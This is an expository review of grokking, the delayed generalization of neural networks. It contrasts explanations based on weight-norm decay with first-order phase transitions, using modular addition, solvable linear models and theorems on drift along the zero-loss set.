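# Slow decay of the weight norm as an explanation of grokking, compared with a first-order phase transition

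## Grokking, weight decay and the two explanations

Grokking is generalization that happens long after a neural network has fitted its training set. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures error on a fixed set of examples. Accuracy on unseen examples (test accuracy) usually improves alongside training accuracy, or stops improving soon afterwards. In a grokking run, the network gets every training example right early but does badly on unseen examples for thousands of steps, then starts to get those right too, with no change to the data or settings.

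Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. One explanation ties the delay in generalization to weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight toward zero. After the network fits the training data, its weights shrink slowly until it reaches a region of smaller weights where it generalizes. Another explanation treats grokking as a first-order phase transition between two distinct states of the network, the same kind of change as water freezing.

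### A run on modular addition

The usual test case is addition modulo a prime p, in which sums wrap around at p like hours on a clock. With p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs, so the whole problem fits in a table. The experimenter trains the network on some cells and holds back the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so it can fill in the missing cells only by learning the table's structure from the training cells, a task Power and colleagues compared to a Sudoku.

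Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of grokking in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, or roughly 3,800 pairs. Each of the 40,000 training steps used the whole training set. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. Repeat runs from other random starting points followed the same course.

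The weights keep changing while test accuracy is flat on the plateau. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on a circle and turns addition into rotation, using five frequencies. They then measured how well the network would have done at earlier points in the run if its output had contained only those frequencies. By that measure, the algorithm began to form after about step 1,400, long before test accuracy moved. From there to step 9,400, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly. It fell sharply between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorized, and the test loss dropped only in this final phase. The phase lasted 4,600 steps, a third of the run up to that point. The late rise in test accuracy looks almost vertical in many graphs of grokking because they often put training steps on a logarithmic axis.

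The best-known example of grokking is more extreme. Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the held-back cells took nearly a million. They left weight decay out of that run to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used it, and when they compared training methods, weight decay helped the most, cutting the data needed by more than half relative to most of the alternatives. Nanda and colleagues, in their own setting, saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions). So the early evidence already showed that weight decay strongly influences grokking but is not always required.

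The delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training set and reaching a stated test accuracy, but researchers set the two thresholds differently. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) count the training set as fitted at 99% training accuracy and grokking as reached at 90% test accuracy. Power and colleagues instead reported the number of steps from the start of training to 99% accuracy on held-out data. The difference can matter a good deal when the plateau is short, but it hardly matters when the plateau is a hundred times longer than the initial fit.

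### What weight decay does after the fit

Write w for the vector of all weights, L for the training loss and ∇L for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent with weight decay updates the weights at step k by

w(k+1) = (1 − ηλ) w(k) − η ∇L(w(k)),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of the decay. If the gradient of the loss vanishes, only the shrinking factor remains, and k steps multiply a weight by (1 − ηλ)^k. For small ηλ this is about exp(−ηλk), because ln(1 − ηλ) is then close to −ηλ. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so an unopposed weight in their run would halve about every 690 steps. Halving either η or λ doubles that time. This is where the claim that the delay scales as 1/(ηλ) comes from.

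Most weights in a fitted network do not shrink this freely. Over the 8,000 steps between 1,400 and 9,400, free decay would have reduced them by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, and the network could not have kept its perfect training accuracy with weights that small. Once decay starts to damage the fit, the training loss rises and its gradient opposes the decay. But the gradient opposes only changes that affect the network's outputs on the training examples, and the weights of a large network can change in many ways that do not.

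The zero-loss set consists of all parameter settings that fit the training data exactly. In large networks it is a continuous surface, because there are far more parameters than the data can determine. A simple example is a network with two weights, a and b, whose output for an input x is abx. If the data require ab = 1, every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 fits perfectly, but the point (4, ¼) is 4.01 from the origin and (1, 1) is 1.41. Weight decay pulls the weights toward the origin and slightly off the curve, and the gradient of the loss pulls them back onto it, so they slide slowly along the curve toward (1, 1). The same slide in a large network is norm drift, a slow fall in the weight norm (the Euclidean length of w) after the network has fitted the data.

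The toy network computes the same function everywhere on its hyperbola, so drift changes nothing about its answers. In a large network two points on the zero-loss set can agree on every training example and disagree on the rest, which is how test accuracy can change while training accuracy stays at 100%. (With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, and the zero-loss set is then an idealization.)

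The speed of the drift also depends on how the software applies the decay. Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient, as if the loss contained an extra penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². Decoupled decay shrinks the weights outside the gradient calculation. The two give identical steps for plain gradient descent. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the steps differ under adaptive methods such as Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size. Adam also divides the coupled decay term by this measure, so weights with a history of large gradients decay less than the others. When the decay term is the only gradient left, the division cancels λ and the weight moves by about η per step.

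*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that momentum, which carries a fraction μ of each update into the next, also breaks the equivalence. In its common form, momentum gradually amplifies a steady pull from coupled weight decay by a factor of 1/(1 − μ), which is ten at μ = 0.9. AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's version of Adam, avoids both distortions; in PyTorch, its decay does not accumulate in the momentum or the gradient scaling. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, as did Power and colleagues in most of their runs, so the factor 1 − ηλ applies directly to those experiments.

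### The norm account

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking in terms of the weight norm. They trained networks at fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after each step, and plotted the resulting losses against the norm. The training loss curve was shaped like an L. It was high at small norms, where the network could not fit the data, and nearly zero at all larger norms. The test loss curve was shaped like a U, lowest in an intermediate band they named the Goldilocks zone. At norms above that band, a network fits its training examples but gets the test examples wrong.

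Suppose a network starts at a large norm. It quickly finds a fit close to its starting point. The training loss is then flat as the norm varies, so its gradient doesn't reduce the norm, and only weight decay moves the network to the Goldilocks zone. Liu and colleagues approximated that descent as free exponential shrinkage, which makes the time it takes proportional to 1/(ηλ). A network that starts at a small norm has no comparable wait, because the training loss is steep there and its gradient increases the norm. The approximation is rough, because a network can't shrink freely while keeping its fit, and exact formulas for the delay come from simpler, linear models.

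If this is right, changing the size of the initial weights should create or remove the delay, and Liu and colleagues tested both. Ordinary training on handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDb) and molecular properties (QM9) shows no such long plateau, but grokking appeared when they enlarged the initial weights. For addition modulo 113, they reduced the initial weights to 0.8 of their usual scale and then held the norm constant, and the gap between fitting and generalizing almost disappeared.

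These experiments did much to make the norm a serious candidate, but neither fully isolates its effect. Enlarging the initial weights also changes the function the network starts from. In a three-layer network with ReLU units (which pass positive signals and block negative ones) and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight. The modular-addition experiment both started with smaller weights and held the norm fixed. When Truong and colleagues later started with small weights but let the norm change freely during training, it drifted back to its usual value and grokking happened at about the usual time, which suggests that holding the norm fixed was what mattered.

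In an ordinary run on modular addition, Liu and colleagues also found that the norm first rises, peaks while the network is overfitting, and then falls below its initial value. To explain the delay, it is therefore better to measure how far the norm must fall from its value after the fit than from its value at initialization. They observed the U-shaped curve, on which the explanation rests, in many settings but did not prove it in general. The curve describes the networks that training tends to find at each norm. It cannot be a property of the norm alone, since multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the norm but not the function.

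### First-order transitions

People often use "phase transition" for any abrupt change, including the late rise in test accuracy. A first-order transition is more specifically a jump between two separate states that both exist near the transition, as their relative favourability reverses. When water freezes, for example, temperature is the control parameter, a quantity set from outside. Density can serve as the order parameter, a measured quantity that distinguishes the states, because ice is noticeably less dense than liquid water. The liquid is more favourable above 0 °C and ice is more favourable below it, so the density of the favoured state jumps at 0 °C without passing through the values in between. Clean water cooled a few degrees below zero can still stay liquid for a long time. It is then in a metastable state, which is locally stable even though a more favourable state exists.

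In the mathematics, the probability of finding a system with order parameter Φ takes the form

p(Φ) ∝ exp(−D·F(Φ)),

where D measures the size of the system and F is a smooth function whose valleys correspond to the possible states. Changing the control parameter raises one valley relative to another. With D = 1,000, a difference of only 0.01 in depth makes the lower valley about e^10, or 22,000, times as probable, if the valleys are equally wide. The typical value of Φ therefore switches almost at once when the depths cross, and the larger the system, the sharper the switch. In a continuous transition, by contrast, the favoured value of Φ moves away from its old position gradually, with no jump. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, apply the first-order scheme to networks, with sample size, noise and network width as the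 control parameters.

This definition concerns which state is favoured as a control parameter changes, and it does not involve time. The norm account, by contrast, concerns how a network moves during training and how fast. In a single grokking run, the experimenter fixes the sample size, the noise, η and λ, and only the step count changes. A steep rise in test accuracy over time is therefore not in itself evidence of a first-order transition. To explain the delay, the first-order account needs two additions, that the network first settles into a metastable state in which it memorizes the data, and a description of how it leaves that state.

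The two accounts are hard to tell apart by casual observation because both involve the same settings. λ sets the speed of the drift in the norm account, and in a first-order account it also acts as a control parameter, since a stronger pull toward zero makes states with large weights less favourable. The amount of data raises the same difficulty. On a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of the cells, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. In a first-order account, this could be because less data makes the generalizing state less favourable. *Omnigrok* instead attributes the dependence on data to the mismatch between the L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves.

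Whether the accounts conflict depends on what the network does during the plateau. It might drift steadily along the zero-loss set without meeting a barrier, or it might stay in a metastable state until it escapes. Slow drift might also bring the network to a point where it changes from one state to another, and the two accounts would then describe different parts of the same process.

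## Linear models in which the delay can be calculated

Free exponential shrinkage only roughly describes norm drift in a neural network, but in linear regression it is exact along some directions in weight space, so the delay can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

A linear model computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of m features of the input x and w holds one weight for each feature. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but training does not change them. Given n examples with answers y₁, …, yₙ, training minimizes

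(1/2n) Σ (w·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Statisticians call this ridge regression. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of w usually fit the data exactly.

### The drift law

The gradient of the squared error is (1/n) Σ (w·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ). Every term is a multiple of some training example's feature vector, so the gradient always lies in the space that those n vectors span. At least m − n directions are perpendicular to all of them. Moving w along such a direction changes no training prediction, and the gradient has no component there. Call the part of w in these directions the unseen part, u. Only weight decay acts on it, so under plain gradient descent

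u(k+1) = (1 − ηλ) u(k).

The training data constrain the remaining directions. Each of these has a singular value σ of the data matrix (the n × m table of training features), which measures how strongly the examples extend along that direction. The distance between the weights and their final value in that direction is multiplied by 1 − η(σ²/n + λ) at each step. If λ is much smaller than σ²/n, the constrained part settles long before the unseen part has moved noticeably.

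Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 0) and answer 1, and a new input has features (1, 1) and the same answer. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.001 and both weights starting at 3, the first weight comes within 0.01 of its final value, 0.999, in about 50 steps. The second weight doesn't affect the prediction on the training example, but it accounts for nearly all of the error on the new input, and it takes about 34,000 steps to fall to 0.1.

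For the general case, let r be the norm of u, with r₀ its value at the start and r* the value at which the model generalizes well enough. Since r(k) = r₀(1 − ηλ)^k, the number of steps is

k = ln(r₀/r*) / −ln(1 − ηλ) ≈ ln(r₀/r*)/(ηλ).

The delay depends much less on the starting norm than on η or λ, because it grows only with the logarithm of the norm. Making the starting norm ten times as large adds 2.3/(ηλ) steps, whatever the original norm was.

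The squared norm shrinks by (1 − ηλ)² per step, so it falls at a rate of about 2ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a tenfold fall in the squared norm takes ln(10)/0.002, or about 1,150 steps, while a tenfold fall in the norm itself takes about 2,300. Published formulas often absorb this factor of two into a constant. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) divide the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms by ηλ, which gives twice the delay expected from free decay, but they state the law only up to a constant factor. They also warn that some authors write the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the half, which doubles the decay for the same λ. A measured delay that differs from a formula by a factor of two is therefore weak evidence against the formula, and the delay's dependence on η and λ is a better test.

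The error caused by the unseen part of the weights depends on the features. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, work out the case of independent Gaussian features of equal strength. The smallest-norm weights that fit the data have no unseen part. Moving a distance r away from them along unseen directions adds r² to the expected squared error on a new input. Weight decay removes this r². If the correct answers come from true weights v, an error of (1 − n/m)‖v‖² remains with n examples and m weights, plus a term for any noise in the answers. With half as many examples as weights, half of ‖v‖² is left. This error remains because decay removes what the random start left in the unseen directions but doesn't recover the part of v that lies there. A linear model therefore groks only if the true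 weights lie mostly in constrained directions, or if the accuracy required is modest.

### A proof for ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, with an early fit to the training data, a long period of poor generalization, and eventual success on new inputs. The model starts from random weights, each with variance ν², and learns by plain gradient descent.

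In the simplest task, the correct answer is always zero, so the model only has to lose its initial weights. The training error then falls at least as fast as (1 − ησ²/n − ηλ)^(2k), where σ is the smallest nonzero singular value. The test error falls no faster than (1 − ηλ)^(2k), with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(m−n)/32), which is close to 1 when m exceeds n by several hundred. Since the norm of all the weights falls at least as fast as (1 − ηλ)^k, the upper and lower bounds on the rate of generalization match.

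The main theorem allows any true weights v. Let k₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and k₂ the first step at which the test error is at most c, for some c no smaller than ε. Then

k₁ ≤ n ln(6b²‖w(0)‖²/ε) / (2ησ²),

k₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s) + ‖v‖)²)] / (4ηλ).

Here b is the length of the longest feature vector, and s is the smallest mean squared output that any weight vector of length one produces on new inputs. The bound on k₁ does not contain λ and the bound on k₂ is proportional to 1/λ, so a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. The 4 in the second denominator comes from a loose inequality in the proof. For ηλ up to 0.01, Xu and colleagues replace the 4 with 2.02, almost exactly the rate at which the squared norm decays.

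The bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ under four conditions:

- The number of examples n is at least of order b⁴‖v‖⁴ ln(1/δ)/ε².
- The number of weights m exceeds n by at least the order of the largest of ln(1/δ), ‖v‖²/ν² and c/(sν²).
- The weight decay λ is at most of order ε/‖v‖² and of order b√ε/‖v‖.
- The learning rate η is below 1/(λ + b²).

The condition on m ensures that the random initial weights are large enough, relative to the true weights, to make the early predictions inaccurate. The condition on n ensures that the model eventually generalizes, because gradient descent ends at weights with norm no larger than that of v, and a model with such small weights cannot do well on n training examples and badly on new ones. For this final stage, the theorem states only that the test error is at most ε at all sufficiently late steps. It therefore proves that the delay is at least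 of order 1/(ηλ) but gives no explicit upper bound.

In their standard experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, ν² = 1 and a threshold of 0.01 for both errors. Their bounds imply that the model fits the training data before roughly step 1,500 and generalizes after about step 12,000. The drift law predicts generalization at about step 23,000. When they varied the settings, the measured times changed as the bounds predicted. The generalization time grew in proportion to 1/λ, both times grew logarithmically with the size of the initial weights, and the model fit smaller training sets sooner. The number of features made little difference.

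A model can count as generalizing in this experiment without learning the true weights. Those weights have length one, and the features have a variance of 1/1,000 each, so a model that answered zero to every input would have a test error of 0.001, well under the threshold. The measured delay is the time the model takes to lose the effect of its random initial weights, much as in the zero-answer task. The theorem has the same limitation whenever all features are equally strong, because its condition on n then forces ε above the error of the zero answer. It covers harder learning problems only when the true weights lie along features much stronger than the average.

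Xu and colleagues found that the delay depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way when they trained both layers of a two-layer network, but the correct answer was again always zero. They also observed the delay when the training answers were noisy, a case their proof does not cover.

### Irrelevant directions and momentum

The weight norm includes every unseen direction, but some of these directions affect no predictions. For example, if a model contains two copies of a feature, raising one copy's weight and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) therefore separates the unseen directions that change predictions on new inputs, called the grokking subspace, from those that change no predictions. Weight decay shrinks the weights along both kinds of direction at the same rate, but only the component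 in the grokking subspace can delay generalization.

Kim also derives the effect of momentum on the delay. For an unseen weight q with coupled decay, each update is μ times the previous one plus a fresh step of −ηλq. Since q changes slowly, the update settles near the value at which it reproduces itself:

update = μ × update − ηλq, so update = −ηλq/(1 − μ).

The weight loses a fraction ηλ/(1 − μ) per step, and the delay becomes

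k ≈ ((1 − μ)/(ηλ)) ln(r₀/r*).

Decoupled weight decay is not added to the running update, so the decay rate stays at ηλ and the delay is longer than with coupled decay by a factor of 1/(1 − μ). The exact coupled rate is −ln ρ, where ρ is the larger solution of ρ² − (1 + μ − ηλ)ρ + μ = 0. The simple formula ηλ/(1 − μ) approximates this rate when ηλ is much smaller than (1 − μ)².

Kim checked the theory on a model with 60 weights, 20-dimensional inputs and eight training examples. The examples constrain eight directions in weight space, another 12 form the grokking subspace, and the remaining 40 don't affect the model's output. At η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and μ = 0.95, the simple formula for coupled decay gives a rate of 0.002 per step, and the exact formula gives 0.00208, which matched the measured rate. With decoupled decay, the predicted and measured rates were both 0.0001. At these settings,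 the slow component therefore takes about 1,100 steps to fall tenfold with coupled decay and 23,000 with decoupled decay.

In another test, Kim paused training at step 3,000, long after the model had fit the training data, and multiplied the grokking component by a factor between 0.03 and 30. Kim also rescaled the same component of the running update, but changed nothing else. No training prediction changed by more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. After training resumed, the step at which the component reached a fixed threshold shifted by 479.67 times the natural logarithm of the factor, exactly as the theory predicts. Making the component ten times larger delayed that step by about 1,100 steps.

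Because the theory solves this model exactly, the agreement mainly confirms the algebra, as Kim acknowledges. But the rescaling does isolate a cause within the model, because it changes the delay without changing the fit, the data or any of the settings. The model also shows why the total weight norm is an imperfect measure. Two thirds of the expected squared norm at the start lies in the 40 directions that affect nothing, so an experimenter could remove most of it without making generalization happen any earlier.

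The test error need not fall at twice the rate of the norm, either. Let v′ be the part of the true weights in the grokking subspace, and u now the model's own part there. With equally strong features, these directions contribute an error of

‖u − v′‖² = ‖u‖² − 2u·v′ + ‖v′‖².

If v′ is zero, the error falls at the doubled rate. Otherwise the middle term, which shrinks at the single rate, eventually determines how fast the error approaches its final value. Kim measured rates of 0.00417 per step in the first case and 0.00208 in the second. When u·v′ is positive, the test error dips below its final value and then rises back to it, because weight decay shrinks the weights past the point where the test error is lowest.

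More momentum shortens the delay only up to a limit. With coupled decay and μ close to 1 − 2√(ηλ), the unseen weights approach zero as fast as they can without oscillating, which is called critical damping. Muscarnera and colleagues show that the number of steps then scales as 1/√(ηλ). At ηλ = 0.0001, the characteristic time is about 100 steps, compared with 10,000 for plain gradient descent. A different optimizer can therefore change even the exponent in the 1/(ηλ) law.

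### Accuracy thresholds and sudden jumps

The test error in these models usually falls smoothly, with no plateau and no jump. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed how both can appear in a graph of accuracy. They trained a linear model to imitate another linear model on Gaussian inputs, and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold ε. The errors on new inputs follow a normal distribution whose variance is the test loss ℓ. Accuracy is then the probability that a normal variable lies within √ε of zero:

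accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2ℓ))).

It reaches 95% when ℓ = ε/4, the point at which √ε equals two standard deviations.

The formula can be combined with the drift law. If the test loss starts at 1,000ε and falls at a rate of 2ηλ, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1 as before, each tenfold fall takes 1,150 steps.

| Step | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000ε | 2.5% |
| 1,150 | 100ε | 8% |
| 2,300 | 10ε | 25% |
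| 3,450 | ε | 68% |
| 4,600 | 0.1ε | 99.8% |

The loss falls by the same factor in each interval, but accuracy rises by less than six points in the first and by 43 in the third, even though the model itself does not change abruptly as it crosses the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how one defines accuracy and involves no change from memorizing to understanding. Xu and colleagues found the same effect in ridge regression, where the test loss fell smoothly but a plateau appeared when they plotted the share of predictions within a fixed error.

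A classifier has a threshold too, since its answer changes only when the score of the correct class overtakes the highest competing score. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that smooth changes in the scores produce a sharp rise in accuracy if many held-out examples cross this threshold at about the same time. This cannot fully explain grokking in modular addition, because the test loss, which has no threshold, also stayed high until the final phase in the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed. An exponential fall in the loss gives a plateau followed by an S-shaped rise, but the rise is not arbitrarily abrupt. In the table, most of it takes more than 2,000 steps, even with an accuracy threshold.

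Much of the analysis by Levi and colleagues involves no weight decay at all. If there are fewer weights than examples, the data constrain every direction, but some only weakly. Writing α for the number of weights divided by the number of examples, they find a delay of

ln(1/(1 − √α)) / (2η(1 − √α)²)

for a very strict threshold. At η = 0.01 this is about 41 steps when α = 0.1 and about 56,000 when α = 0.9. The cause is again a set of slow directions that matter more for new inputs than for the training set, but here the training gradient itself moves the weights along them. With more weights than examples and no decay, the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/α of its initial value, because the unseen part never moves. Adding weight decay lets the loss fall further, on the 1/(ηλ) timescale.

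A delay in a linear model is therefore not by itself evidence that weight decay caused it. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) likewise describes a solvable model that groks without regularization. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. It also describes how adding spurious dimensions to the inputs can lengthen the delay, which fits the idea that irrelevant inputs give a model more to unlearn.

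### What linear models leave out

The most important thing these linear models leave out is the learning of new features. Suppose a linear model receives the two numbers of a modular sum, a and b, as separate symbols, as the networks in the earlier experiments do. Its score for an answer c is the sum of a term that depends on a and c and a term that depends on b and c. In the complete addition table, each first number occurs with each correct answer exactly once, and so does each second number. The average score of the correct answers therefore equals the average score of all answers, so the correct answer cannot have the highest score in every cell. Shrinking the weights does not change this. Giving every pair of numbers its own feature does not help either, because the weights for pairs outside the training set decay to zero. A network that groks modular addition has to build something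 like the circular representation that Nanda and colleagues found.

Pracher and colleagues describe how weight decay could drive this construction. In ridge regression, decay leaves a fraction λ/(σ²/n + λ) of the target unfitted along each constrained direction, and this fraction is largest where the features represent the target worst. The remaining error has no further effect in a linear model, but in a network it keeps producing gradients that change the features, and the changed features then reduce the error. For networks in which rescaling all the weights rescales the output by a fixed power, trained with squared loss and coupled decay, Pracher and colleagues derive that the useful features grow slowly, again over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Their derivation follows one component of the task at a time and assumes that correcting the error in that component strengthens the corresponding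 feature, so it is less complete than the linear proofs. Since fixed and changing features can both give the 1/(ηλ) law, confirming the law in a network does not establish that the linear mechanism operates there.

The linear theory applies to a network only if its outputs stay nearly linear in the weights for the whole delay. Truong and colleagues assume this in their delay law. Their sufficient condition requires a width far above 2,000, but their transformer had a width of 128. They reply that the norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly in all their runs. This is indirect support, because the norm can fall exponentially while the features change. In Kim's modular-addition run, the unseen directions rotated substantially during training.

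*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures the unseen part of the weights in trained networks, defined as the part along directions that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. The networks were trained on addition modulo 31 with Adam and weight decays up to 0.003. At epoch 300, the norm of this part was lower in every grokking run than in every run without decay, which agrees with the drift law. But the runs with a weight decay of 0.0001 had a norm of 31.3 at that point and later grokked, while at least one configuration with a lower norm only memorized. No single threshold on this norm early in training predicted which networks would generalize, although by the end every grokking configuration had a smaller norm than every memorizing one. Since different networks may need different values of r*, the drift law can describe the rate correctly without predicting whether a network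 will generalize.

Linear regression also cannot undergo a first-order transition during training. Its loss with weight decay has a single minimum, so there is no metastable state or barrier to cross. The linear results prove that a long delay can arise without a barrier, but they do not rule out a barrier in a network, whose loss can have many local minima.

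## Nonlinear networks: fitting first, then drifting along the zero-loss set

In linear regression, the directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss are the same everywhere in weight space, so weight decay shrinks the weights along them without the loss counteracting it. In a network, the zero-loss set is curved, so these directions change as the weights move. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with weak decay still has two phases, a fast fit to the data followed by a slow drift along the zero-loss set.

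### Two timescales

The theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps:

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw.

Time t corresponds to ηk after k steps, so a time of 1/λ is 1/(ηλ) steps.

Weak decay has almost no effect at first. Boursier and colleagues show that the training paths with and without decay stay within a constant times λt·e^(ct) of each other, where c depends on how sharply the loss curves. At any fixed time t, this bound goes to zero as λ does. The network therefore approaches the point on the zero-loss set that it would have reached without decay, and gets close within a time of order ln(1/λ). For λ = 0.0001, ln(1/λ) is about 9, while 1/λ is 10,000.

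The slow phase becomes visible when time is measured in units of 1/λ. Setting s = λt turns the equation into

dw/ds = −w − (1/λ)∇L(w).

Away from the zero-loss set, the second term is now enormous, and it pushes the weights back toward the set. It has almost no component along the set, so it cannot stop them from sliding. In the limit of small λ, the motion follows

dw/ds = −P(w)w,

where P(w) is the orthogonal projection onto the directions tangent to the set at w. The projection removes the part of the decay's pull that would damage the fit, which leaves the direction that reduces the norm fastest among those that preserve the fit.

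The proof uses a map Φ that sends each point near the zero-loss set to the point that training without decay would reach from there. Moving down the loss gradient does not change this destination, so the large term (1/λ)∇L drops out of the equation for Φ(w) and only the decay term remains. Since w stays very close to Φ(w) when λ is small, the two follow the same path in the limit as λ → 0.

The slow equation also gives the speed of norm drift:

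d‖w‖²/ds = −2‖P(w)w‖².

The norm never rises during the slow phase, and it falls at the free rate only where weight decay pulls entirely along the zero-loss set. On the hyperbola ab = 1 from the earlier two-weight example, 99% of the pull at (4, ¼) lies along the curve. At (1, 1) the pull is perpendicular to the curve, so the drift stops. When the equation is solved from (4, ¼), the norm falls from 4.01 to 1.71 at s = 1 and 1.42 at s = 2, close to the minimum of 1.41. Under free decay, it would have been 1.47 and 0.54 at those times. In linear regression, P is the same everywhere, and the equation reduces to exponential decay of the unseen part.

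The theorem needs a smooth loss and makes three further assumptions:

- The path without weight decay stays bounded, and so settles at some point.
- The stationary points connected to that point form a smooth surface, with no corners or crossings.
- The loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction off the surface, which rules out saddle points on it.

If training without decay gets stuck at a poor local minimum, the same drift starts from there, along a surface of nonzero loss. The drift can stop at a local minimum of the norm instead of reaching the smallest norm on the surface. The theorem describes a limit and gives no practical estimate of how small λ must be for a particular network.

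Boursier and colleagues say that the theorem is purely about optimization and does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss. To connect the drift with grokking, they rely on the observation that smaller weights often go with better generalization, and on examples in which the reason for this is known.

### Three regression experiments

One example is matrix completion, in which a model fills in a table from some of its entries. Boursier and colleagues generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, which means it can be built from three patterns of rows and columns. They fitted half its entries with a product UVᵀ of two 20 × 10 matrices, using η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. The training loss fell quickly, and by about t = 1, or 100 steps, the product had more large singular values than the true matrix. From about t = 100, all but three of them began to shrink toward zero. By t = 10,000, or 10/λ, the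 product matched the true matrix, including the entries not used in training.

Minimizing the norm favours the right answer here because the target has only three nonzero singular values. Among all pairs U and V with a given product, the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) equals the sum of the product's singular values, and minimizing that sum tends to make some of them exactly zero.

A second experiment used a diagonal linear network, which multiplies two weights together for each feature. The target combined three of 61 Fourier features, and the network was trained on only 12 points. With λ = 0.0001, it fitted them by t = 100 and reached the smallest-norm fit, which used few features, by about t = 100,000. Boursier and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a curve made of three ReLU functions. It first fitted the points with a function that generalized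 poorly, and much later reached a simpler one with fewer bends. The theorem doesn't cover this last result because ReLU is not smooth.

The theorem also has a gap in the two smooth examples, because their zero-loss sets are not smooth at certain singular points, where weights vanish or matrices lose rank. Boursier and colleagues can apply the slow equation near any regular point, but their results about where the drift ends do not hold if it ends at a singular point. The solutions that generalize in the experiments are sparse or low-rank, and such solutions are often singular points. The theory therefore explains how the weights leave the memorizing solution better than it explains how they reach the generalizing one.

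### Drift that builds new features

The linear models could not learn modular addition because their features were fixed. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows how a falling weight norm can change a network's features even after the training loss has reached zero.

Musat concurrently gave much the same description of the slow phase for networks trained with squared loss. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the training loss and the weight penalty, here λ‖w‖², so a network that starts from a perfect fit can never have a training loss above λ times its starting squared norm. Weak decay therefore keeps the network close to the zero-loss set. Musat also proves that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to this set as the weights approach it.

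Musat also shows that, for almost every choice of training answers, the zero-loss set contains no singular points. But answers with an exact structure can be exceptions. At a rank-3 solution of the matrix problem above, small changes to U and V can move the product in only 111 independent directions, fewer than the 200 observed entries, so the solution is singular.

To follow the features, Musat considers a two-layer network with more hidden units than training examples, and assumes that the second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Let H contain the hidden units' outputs, with one row per training example, and let Y contain the correct answers. The total squared norm is then a function of the first layer W₁ alone:

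‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y).

The trace is the squared norm of the second layer. It is small when the hidden units represent the inputs in a way that lets small output weights produce the right answers. Reducing the total norm therefore improves the representation. With X for the inputs, A for (HHᵀ)⁻¹, g′ for the slope of the activation function and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the first layer moves according to

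dW₁/ds = Xᵀ[(AYYᵀAH) ⊙ g′(XW₁)] − W₁.

The last term is ordinary weight decay. The first term changes the features, and it comes entirely from the pressure to keep the second layer small.

Musat simulated this equation for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the pairs for training. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% by about step 2,000. Each step advanced s by 0.001, so generalization was complete after about two decay times. The first layer arranged the numbers on circles, the same kind of representation that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. The simulation had no noise and the weight norm fell steadily, so a network can stay at chance and then build new features without activated escape.

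The simulation approximates training by solving for the second layer exactly at every step, so the training loss is zero from the start and there is no separate fitting phase. Weak decay does not justify assuming that the second layer adapts instantly, because both layers drift on the same 1/λ timescale.

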